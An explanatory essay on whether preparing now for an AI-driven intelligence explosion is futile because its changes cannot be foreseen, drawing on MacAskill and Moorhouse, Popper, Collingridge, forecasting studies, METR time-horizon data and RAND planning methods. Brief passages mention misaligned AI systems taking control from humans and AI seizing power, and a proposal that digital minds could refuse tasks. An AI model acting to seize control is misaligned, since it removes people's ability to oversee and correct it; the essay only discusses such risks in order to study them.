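# Is it futile to prepare now for the changes advanced AI may bring because they cannot be foreseen?

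## What does the objection say, and what is it an objection to?

The unpredictability objection is the argument that people cannot usefully prepare now for the changes advanced AI may bring, because nobody can foresee them. It comes up in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all such work. Some researchers expect these systems to take over much of science and engineering and to set off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid and sustained rise in the combined capabilities of AI systems. New technologies, and the political trouble that tends to follow them, would then arrive much faster than they do today.

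The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, that people should start preparing anyway. Their main claim is that preparing for AGI involves far more than alignment, the work of building AI whose goals fit what the people responsible for it intend. They say that some of the other problems will arrive before any AI can help with them, and that people can solve others only by starting early. They are arguing against the view that alignment settles everything, because humanity loses control for good if it fails and aligned AI solves the remaining problems if it succeeds.

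They never name an "unpredictability objection". Their answer to it is spread across three short passages, headed "Unknown unknowns", "Prepare despite uncertainty" and "Be ready to adapt".

### A century in a decade

The phrase "century in a decade" means a hundred years of technological progress, at the past century's rate, within ten years. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon by mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, the Manhattan Project starts that October, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis, which actually lasted thirteen days, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

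The danger is that some things would not speed up with the rest. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, only faster. But people would still think, learn and argue at the speed they do now, and institutions would still follow their usual schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, must give at least 15 days' public notice of an advisory committee meeting, and in 2020 its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this would be equivalent to the century unfolding at its normal speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba and thought that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

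The case for expecting anything like this rests on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, or roughly 1.5-fold over a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model from growth economics in which more research effort brings more progress, but with diminishing returns, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. In this model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year.

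Their conservative case covers the decade after AI systems match the research effort of all human scientists. It assumes that limited electricity has already stopped training runs from growing, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement in a self-sustaining loop. Efficiency and the computing power for running AI systems keep improving, though more slowly than now. Research effort still grows about fivefold a year. Over ten years it grows by a factor of 5<sup>10</sup>, or about ten million, which in the model amounts to more than three hundred years of progress.

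Laboratory work will not speed up to match, since drug trials and building equipment take time. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, and the conservative figure is still a thousand times larger. They chose that allowance by judgement rather than deriving it from data, so a reader who thinks experiments will slow research much more severely could reasonably disagree. They conclude that a century's worth of progress in a decade, or more, is more likely than not.

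They want people to prepare for "grand challenges", which they define as developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. The best known is AI takeover, in which misaligned systems take control from humans. Others include new weapons, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and far larger nuclear arsenals. A dictator with a loyal automated army could rule without human supporters, and a regime could lock in its values for centuries. People will have to decide what legal and moral standing digital minds have, and who may claim resources in space. Competition may reward the most reckless companies and countries. AI may improve public reasoning or corrupt it. Abundance is also on the list, because societies can fail to share it. The last entry is "unknown unknowns", developments that nobody has yet imagined.

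### The argument in steps

That last entry is where the objection gets its grip. In steps, it runs:

1. Nobody can foresee the results of a century of change within a decade.
2. Useful preparation for those results requires foreseeing them.
3. So preparing for them now is futile.

MacAskill and Moorhouse grant most of the first premise. They write that the technologies nobody has imagined "might be most of them", and that conceptual breakthroughs are even harder to predict. They return to 1925, when many of the coming century's major challenges were "not even close to foreseeable in advance", even for somebody who tried hard. But they cannot grant the whole premise, because they have just described nine families of challenges that they foresee in outline.

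They reject the second premise. They say that decision-makers in 1925 could not have anticipated the coming century precisely, but that this "doesn't mean we can't prepare". It means choosing preparations that don't depend on a single forecast, such as improving decision-making in general.

The objection works only if "foresee" means the same thing in both premises. If it means knowing in detail which inventions will come, when, and with what effects, then the first premise, that we cannot foresee the changes, is very plausible. But the second, that preparing requires foreseeing them, looks false, since a town can train a fire brigade without knowing which house will burn. If "foresee" means knowing roughly what sort of trouble to expect, the second premise is plausible but the first is in doubt. Anyone pressing the objection has to identify a level of foresight that preparation requires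 and that people lack.

The objection also comes in a weak and a strong form. The weak form is a claim about odds, that most preparation will prove irrelevant because people will spend years on problems that never arise, while the important problems will be ones nobody thought of. If *p* is the chance that a preparation proves relevant, *B* the benefit when it does and *C* the value of the resources it uses, the work is worth doing whenever *pB* is greater than *C*. A low *p* does not make the effort futile when the stakes are large and the work uses few resources, and MacAskill and Moorhouse hold that we would lose little by doing much of the preparation they favour, even if it proves unnecessary.

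In its strong form, the objection is that nobody can tell whether preparing helps or harms. The sign of *B* is then unknown, so the calculation fails whatever the estimate of *p*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself gives an example. Legal rights for digital minds might give AI systems less reason to seize power, because they could pursue their aims openly, but might also make a takeover easier, because the systems would start from a stronger position. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, meaning that we have no good reason to think an act's total effects are better rather than worse than an alternative's.

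The unpredictability objection is easy to confuse with doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. Most of what MacAskill and Moorhouse write under "Prepare despite uncertainty" addresses that doubt. They compare preparing to buying home insurance, which nobody can do once a fire has started. The comparison is less effective against the unpredictability objection, because a householder who buys fire insurance knows what a fire is. Even if everybody agreed on the date of the explosion, the objector could still say that nobody can foresee its results.

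Other people favour deferral, leaving a problem until aligned superintelligence can help to solve it. Their argument does not depend on ignorance. Anyone who expects AI to transform drug discovery soon has little to gain from screening more compounds by hand today, even though the task is clear.

### Older versions of the argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a logical argument for the first premise in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), his attack on theories that claim to find laws of historical development. As Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines it, Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who predicts the content of a discovery has already made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course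 of history.

An intelligence explosion would produce an enormous amount of new knowledge in a short time, so Popper's argument should apply to it especially strongly. But he did not think the argument ruled out every social prediction. Economists can still say what will probably happen under given conditions, and many of the forecasts in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* are conditional in this way. For example, if machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a dictator will depend on fewer people, and we can predict this without knowing how the machines will be built.

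David Collingridge, who worked in science and technology studies, added the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary of one half of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change is slow and expensive. His example, as Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they could not have anticipated air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline. Today everybody knows the harms, but too much else depends on the car for anyone to change it quickly. At ten times the speed, getting from the car of 1908 to today's would take about twelve years, and the period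 in which change is easy would presumably shrink too.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy and inexpensive to correct, rather than concluding that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice from his work: keep several technical options open, reduce the dogmatism of experts, and avoid depending on a few very large installations when many small ones would do. This advice is inconsistent with the second premise, and it predates the worry about a century in a decade by some forty years.

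Croy, a philosopher, thought the advice required more foresight than Collingridge thought possible. Flexibility costs money, and a manufacturer in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it, and so could not have known how much flexibility to buy. Croy argued that under gross ignorance "there is no reason to prefer one development path over another", and one may as well choose at random. This is nearly the strong form of the objection. His own view was milder, since he believed that most technologies are predictable to some degree and that developers should keep some easily corrected options among those they pursue. But his criticism applies to anyone who rejects the second premise outright, because even the most general preparation requires some idea of what could go wrong and how badly.

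In *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark* (2007), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated unpredictable long-term effects as one of several obstacles to judging a technological revolution in its early stages. Another was that such revolutions reshape culture and perhaps human nature, so later generations may not judge the results by the planner's standards. *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a short precis on the same theme, suggests imagining how present-day methods of ethical assessment would have fared if people had applied them to earlier revolutions, such as farming or the printing press. The likely lesson is modesty about long-range prediction. The precis then discusses how a society's institutions gather information, decide what to regulate and fund, and carry out those decisions. It already contains much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply.

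The economist Tyler Cowen applied the argument to AI in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody at the beginning of printing or the use of fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring. In his view, people can predict a radical technology's short-term effects imperfectly, and little beyond them. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He was objecting to people who had argued themselves into expecting AI to destroy humanity. He thought that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together, so anyone who reasons about the future from a blank slate grows gloomier the longer they continue.

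Cowen accepted the first premise about as fully as anyone has, but he did not conclude that preparation was futile. He supported work on alignment and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, a grant programme. He concluded that society should go ahead with AI, partly because the stable era his readers had grown up in was ending whatever they chose.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what it would do. He then tries to defend Cowen's reasoning, but each attempt fails. No invention has yet wiped out humanity, but one could equally argue that more intelligent human species have replaced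 their predecessors every time. Counting scenarios might give extinction one chance in a hundred, but that figure would depend on how many scenarios one had invented. Alexander's own rule, that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50 per cent, seems open to the same complaint, because it also depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

He was also a little unfair to Cowen, who expected a great deal of disruption and never wrote that all would be well. The starship is still a good reply to anyone who infers from our ignorance that we are safe, but it is a weaker reply to the objection that preparation is futile. An objector can agree that the ship may kill everyone and still ask what people on the ground could usefully do before anybody knows who is on board. The answer depends partly on how much they can find out while the ship is on its way.

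## How much of such change can be foreseen?

The concession about 1925 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is hard to check, since nobody can ask people of that time to try harder to foresee the coming century. Arb Research, a small consultancy, took a more practical approach in a study that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite. It collected old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and counted how many had come true.

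Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* why he asked for the study. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future. Cowen warned against choosing people who are famous for having been right, so Karnofsky chose these three, whom readers remember for their stories. Arb ignored the fiction and gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. It extracted every prediction about technology it could find. Scorers marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Karnofsky's figures cover predictions that looked at least thirty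 years ahead, and the percentages leave out the ambiguous ones.

| | All predictions | What technology could do | Difficult (4 or 5) | Difficult, about technology, with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

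Together the three writers got 171 of 389 predictions right, or 44 per cent. Karnofsky thinks one could call them mediocre but not hopeless, and the individual predictions support this. In 1964 Asimov correctly expected that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did much worse, and some of his correct predictions were only that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen.

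The writers were less accurate about the effects of technology on society. They made 173 predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or with culture, and got 61 of them right, or 35 per cent, against 51 per cent for predictions about what technology could do. Most of the grand challenges are social. How a government will use a million capable robots, for example, may be harder to foresee than the robots themselves.

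Reviews of professional futurists give broadly similar results. A 2002 paper found that about 45 per cent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, but his predictions from the same year about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right. Karnofsky lists two more papers, which report accuracy rates of 76 and 37 per cent, though he had read only their abstracts. He points out that such rates are hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the predictions were.

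Luke Muehlhauser, who researched the subject for Open Philanthropy, concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he read them as claiming to be 90 to 95 per cent sure. Karnofsky replies that overconfident people can still make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right. He is right, but overconfidence matters a lot to anyone who has to act on a forecast. A government that is 95 per cent sure of a forecast will see little reason to pay for a fallback, but if its forecasts were only as accurate as Kahn and Wiener's, it would need one about half the time.

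All these studies start from predictions that somebody made, so they don't measure what everybody missed. A writer in 1925 who made ten correct forecasts but never thought of nuclear weapons would score 100 per cent. To measure the omissions, a researcher would have to list the developments that mattered most and then look for people who had described them beforehand. Karnofsky reports no study that did this, though it is the measurement most relevant to the objection, because unknown unknowns are omissions by definition.

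The speed of an intelligence explosion would make forecasting even harder. If a century of change takes ten years, a forecast for the third year is about as ambitious as the shortest forecasts in Karnofsky's tables, and a forecast for the tenth is like looking a hundred years ahead. Even so, the record counts against the weak form of the objection, because even Heinlein's one-in-three chance of being right would be enough to justify preparing for the worst dangers that people can name.

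### Forecasts of AI

Predictions about AI itself offer a more direct test, though over much shorter periods. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential and catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting, and 89 experts. It rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the near-term questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

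Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than participants had expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that between 2021 and 2023 AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the actual scores were among the high results they had thought very unlikely.

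These forecasters misjudged a test score only a few years ahead, and the social effects of AI are surely harder to predict. But they have repeatedly expected AI progress to be slower than it was, which is a reason to start preparing sooner.

MacAskill admits that superforecasters do not share many of his views. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that they tend to take the "outside view", which starts from how things have usually gone. Technological progress has been fairly steady for a hundred years, so they expect it to stay that way. He once used similar reasoning to argue against the idea that people now live at an unusually important time. He now prefers the "inside view", which means working out what drives a change and following the underlying trends, even when they imply that the larger pattern is about to break.

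His clearest example is the coronavirus. In January and February 2020 infections were growing exponentially, and anyone who took the growth seriously could see that it would transform ordinary life, although little in recent experience suggested it would. He thinks people who reasoned this way were also right about the timing of the vaccine, the spread of solar power and the progress of AI, and that some of them bet their own money and did far better than the market.

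He also argues that the next five or ten years should bring an unusual amount of progress in AI, because spending on it is growing from a tiny part of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. Popper allowed this kind of conditional prediction.

MacAskill's comparison of the two ways of reasoning is weaker evidence than the tournament. He says that he made it only informally and wishes he had done it properly. The successes he counts also come from people he knows, which makes it easy to remember their good predictions and forget the bad ones. The tournament partly supports him on AI, where the superforecasters did worse than the experts, but the two groups did equally well overall, so it gives no general reason to prefer the inside view.

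### One extrapolation, checked

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains an extrapolation that we can now compare with events. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50 per cent chance of success. It measures how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

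In March 2025 the best systems had a time horizon of about one hour, and the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse extended that trend. November 2026 was twenty months later, so the trend predicts:

1 hour × 2<sup>20/7</sup> ≈ 7 hours

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of that month, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months means doubling about every 4.2 months. At the old pace, AI would have reached 27 hours around December 2027, about thirteen months later than it did. The extrapolation was right about the direction but underestimated the pace, as the tournament's forecasters did.

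The comparison is rough because METR used new and harder tasks for the later figure. On the older set, it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Even a modest change of tasks can shift the estimated trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take them eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

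The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if an error that large had inflated the November figure but not the starting point, the horizon would still be about 12 hours, well above the 7 hours the trend predicted.

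However, people who try to correct for past caution can overshoot. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by that August. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. The arguments were about mechanisms, chiefly that developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers did scale it up, but the jump he had thought possible did not follow.

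It is even harder to say what a longer time horizon means for work outside the test. METR's older tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. It warned that the speed-up may not be general. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

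Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on METR's measure, against internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam credits METR with trying to close this gap. But if he is right, somebody could predict the trend in METR's measure perfectly and still badly misjudge how much research AI will take over, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of rapid technological change depends on AI doing that research.

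### Trends, problems and inventions

Trends are much easier to foresee than particular inventions. The time horizon is a trend that people can measure and extend, and they seem to get its direction right more easily than its speed. By contrast, a physicist in 1925 who could explain how a fission bomb works would already have discovered fission, as Popper's argument implies.

The type of problem, a rough description of what might go wrong without explaining how, falls between the two. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* in 1914, twenty-four years before the discovery of fission. He got the physics wrong, imagining bombs that kept exploding long after they landed. But a reader could still have asked how governments would behave once a single aircraft could destroy a city, because that question did not depend on the physics. Wells therefore foresaw at least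 one of the great challenges after 1925 as a type of problem.

But Wells also wrote about Martian invaders and a time machine, and a reader in 1914 could not reliably tell which of his ideas to take seriously. The objector can therefore still argue that it is easy to imagine types of problem but hard to know which few deserve money and attention. Trends help with that choice, though not with problems that nobody has yet described. When MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that machines may replace soldiers and officials, they can point to measured growth in AI capabilities. Wells had no comparable evidence for his bomb.

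### Has early work paid off before?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 seems to be a good example of preparation that worked without detailed foresight. It bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other territory in space, and from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Diplomats agreed on it more than two years before anyone walked on the Moon. They did not foresee reusable rockets or private networks of thousands of satellites. They only needed to see that countries able to reach the Moon might want to claim it or put weapons there. They left some later questions open, including whether a company may keep what it mines on the Moon.

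In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Researchers had already paused some experiments. Those attending agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for experiments that looked more dangerous. Nobody knew how large the danger was, and it turned out smaller than many had feared, so regulators later relaxed the rules. The scientists had prepared for a type of problem, got its size wrong and corrected the mistake easily, much as Collingridge would advise a few years later. It is unclear whether they prevented any harm.

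In both cases people acted after the technology had appeared. The treaty came ten years after Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Asilomar came a few years after the first gene-splicing experiments. These cases are evidence that a rough idea of the problem can be enough to act on once the technology exists. At ten times the speed, the decade between Sputnik and the treaty would have lasted one year, which is very little time to negotiate.

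MacAskill gives an example of work that began much further ahead. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he found them frustrating because the ideas seemed "pie-in-the-sky" and unlikely to have much effect. He now thinks he was wrong, and says that the work has been enormously influential and that most people who use its ideas do not know where they came from. This is one participant's recollection, and it does not show that the work made AI safer. But it suggests that people can develop useful concepts for a problem long before the technology exists.

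We cannot infer from three remembered successes how often early work succeeds. People remember the Outer Space Treaty because countries adopted it, and *Superintelligence* because AI became important. A fair estimate would need a list of early efforts compiled before anyone knew their outcomes, and that list would surely include failures such as the Moon Agreement of 1979. Its drafters foresaw that countries might compete for the Moon's resources and proposed an international system for sharing them, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China never joined.

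## What preparation could work without a forecast?

Good preparation evidently depends on more than foresight, since the drafters of the Moon Agreement foresaw their problem and still failed, while the biologists at Asilomar misjudged theirs and coped well enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends two kinds of preparation that need little foresight. Cross-cutting measures improve decisions whatever the challenge turns out to be. Robust measures address one challenge but look good across many possible futures.

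### Cross-cutting and robust measures

Many of the cross-cutting measures are AI tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to start building systems that forecast events, check claims and arguments as people make them, and advise or tutor officials. They think people can influence which AI products appear first, because companies choose which projects get major investment. A good fact-checking system could then be in wide use before AI-generated propaganda gets much better, and its designers would not need to know what the propaganda would be about.

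Officials also need permission to use such tools. In early 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments could relax those restrictions, sign confidentiality agreements with developers and train staff before AI advice becomes vital.

Developers could also decide in advance how AI should behave in rare but dangerous situations. Suppose an AI has instructions to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President orders something that may be unconstitutional. Somebody has to decide how sure the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses, and they can decide this without knowing what the order will be.

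If AI improves in modest steps, there may never be a day when everybody accepts that something serious has started. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half of the labour of machine-learning researchers. Governments could draw up plans now and act on them only when that sign appears. But it would be hard to measure. AI might write half of the researchers' code long before it makes half of their decisions, and a company that disliked the plans could pick the measure that suited it.

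Robust measures address a known type of problem. To prepare for engineered pathogens, governments can stockpile protective equipment, build systems to detect new diseases and install far-ultraviolet lamps to disinfect indoor air. The lamps should work against many airborne germs, including some that nobody has designed yet.

For digital minds, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimum standards. A sentient system should be able to express its interests, refuse a task for good reasons and say that it wants to leave its situation. A digital person might also need a right to leave permanently, since anyone with a saved copy could restart it. They think the most useful work now is research into which rights would be desirable, and they do not favor granting as many as possible.

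They make similar suggestions for space. Countries could agree that nobody may send missions beyond the solar system without broad international consent. Limits on claiming resources could take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent the size of Earth's. A country that thinks neither event will happen would expect to give up nothing by agreeing.

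All the robust measures require people to foresee a type of problem, though not its details. Only the cross-cutting measures offer any help with types of problem nobody has foreseen. MacAskill and Moorhouse support this claim with the general argument that better decisions help with everything. They do not test it against past surprises, for example by asking whether governments with better advisers handled them better. The claim is plausible, but it needs evidence more than any other part of their reply.

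### What can wait

Manual drug searches can wait for better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also put off most work on nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build things atom by atom, and on technology that reshapes people's preferences. They expect both to come late, when superintelligence can help. They would still like a few people to become experts on these technologies, in case the technologies affect other challenges.

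MacAskill and Moorhouse would not put off work on challenges that arrive before superintelligence can help. A group of people might use fairly capable AI to seize a government or a company, and any later superintelligence would then belong to that group. They expect this danger to come before AI takeover, since a takeover is easier for AI systems that have powerful human helpers.

In other cases, the chance to deal with a challenge comes before the challenge itself. Countries are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules could affect how many armed drones they build later. Machine-learning researchers can refuse to work for reckless companies, and could form a union to do so together, but they will lose that influence once AI can do their jobs. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives typically hold their posts for years,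 so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may well be those whom voters and boards chose before it.

One reason to start early is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with power. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them.

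To see why, suppose that a country values its share by the share's square root, so that each extra slice matters less than the one before:

Sure 20 per cent: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

20 per cent chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 = 0.2

On the same assumption, an equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Each side should accept it unless it puts its own chance of winning above 71 per cent, so both can be rather overconfident and still agree. But if one side becomes 90 per cent sure of winning, it will refuse, and a side that has already won has no selfish reason to share anything. A deal therefore becomes less likely as the race becomes easier to predict, so in this one case not knowing the future helps people prepare.

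The winner would also have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to. A country that expects its rival to cheat gains nothing from signing, however large the calculated benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very challenging, though they hope AI could help.

Deciding what to defer also takes some foresight. Putting off work on nanotechnology, for example, means judging whether it will arrive before or after AI that can manage it, though not exactly when. If MacAskill and Moorhouse have the order wrong, they are putting off the wrong work. The order is easier to guess than the dates, but Croy's complaint that flexible planning relies on hidden forecasts still partly applies.

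### The insurance argument in numbers

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance only in words, but it is easy to write the comparison as an inequality. Preparing is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of an intelligence explosion, *r* is the share of the loss that the preparation averts, *L* is the size of the loss and *c* is the cost. Take *p* = 0.5, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 1. Then 500 × *r* must be greater than 1, so the preparation breaks even if it averts 0.2 per cent of the loss. If the chance of an explosion is only 10 per cent, it has to avert 1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

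The inequality is a good answer to people who doubt that an explosion will happen, because even a large cut in *p* leaves a low threshold. The unpredictability objection concerns *r*. Suppose a preparation has only a 1 per cent chance of being relevant to what happens. To reach an average of 0.2 per cent, it must avert 20 per cent of the loss when it is relevant, which is a lot to ask of one programme. A preparation with a 50 per cent chance of being relevant needs to avert only 0.4 per cent. Measures that would help in many different scenarios therefore have an advantage, even if each helps only a little.

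The option of leaving a problem to later AI also affects *r*, which should count only the loss that nobody would have averted otherwise. If later AI would have solved the problem in time, *r* is close to zero, however good the early work was.

Preparation can cost very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to "if-then commitments", promises to take a precaution if a test shows that AI has a certain dangerous ability. Until then, people pay only for designing and running the test. However, the inequality compares preparing with doing nothing, and a government with a limited budget also has to compare one preparation with another. Far more projects might satisfy the inequality on paper than anyone could fund.

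The argument assumes that *r* is positive, which the strong form of the objection disputes. If *r* is negative, a large *L* is a reason against preparing.

*How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that expected-value calculations work well for comparing global health charities with good evidence behind them, but are often the wrong tool when uncertainty is high. It looks instead to people who plan under uncertainty for a living, starting with RAND, an American policy research institute.

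### Ranking plans across many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes (2003) answered something very like the unpredictability objection. They observed that a long run of failed predictions had put policymakers off thinking more than a few months or years ahead. They proposed asking which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

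Their method became known as robust decision making. It starts with the plans, whereas an ordinary analysis starts with a best estimate of the future and looks for the plan that suits it. The analysts run each plan through a computer model many times, changing the assumptions, to find the futures in which it fails. Then they try to repair the plan and test it again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions, and warns that relying on predictions can be dangerous when the world is changing fast. RAND has used the method on practical questions, such as which mix of munitions to plan for (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016, *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*).

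A common way to compare the plans is by regret, the gap between how well a plan does in some future and how well the best available plan would have done in the same future. For example, a government might buy a vaccine against the pathogen it fears most, or spend the same money on detecting outbreaks and training staff. The invented figures below show the net benefit of each plan.

| Plan | Feared pathogen | Different pathogen | No outbreak | Largest regret |
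|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the vaccine | 95 | −5 | −5 | 55 |
| Detection and training | 60 | 50 | −5 | 35 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

Detection and training is not the single best option if the feared pathogen arrives or if none does, but it has the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could fall short of the best option. The vaccine has the higher expected benefit only if the feared pathogen is more than about 1.6 times as likely as a different one. Officials may find it easier to judge whether it is that much more likely than to estimate the probability of each disease.

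The method can only test options against possibilities that someone has thought to include. If nobody had included the column for a different pathogen, the vaccine would have come out ahead, with a largest regret of only 5. An analyst can add a column for a disease that nobody has identified, because its effects would resemble those of known diseases. It is much harder to add one for a development that nobody can describe, since there is nothing to base the figures on. So robust decision making handles ignorance about which problem will come, or how large it will be, much better than it handles unknown unknowns.

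Part of the remedy is to choose plans that change as people learn more. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cuts from becoming too expensive. MacAskill and Moorhouse's trigger point works similarly. In both cases, people decide in advance what they will do under certain conditions, so they do not have to forecast when or whether those conditions will arise.

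### RAND's advice on superintelligence

RAND has since applied similar thinking to superintelligence. Its 2026 paper on how the United States can secure an advantage "on an uncertain path to superintelligence" recommends a strategy called Freedom of Action. Jack Clark, who has a stake in the subject as a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarises the paper in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). He says RAND thinks too much is unknown to settle on one course, and wants the country to spend money now on keeping several open.

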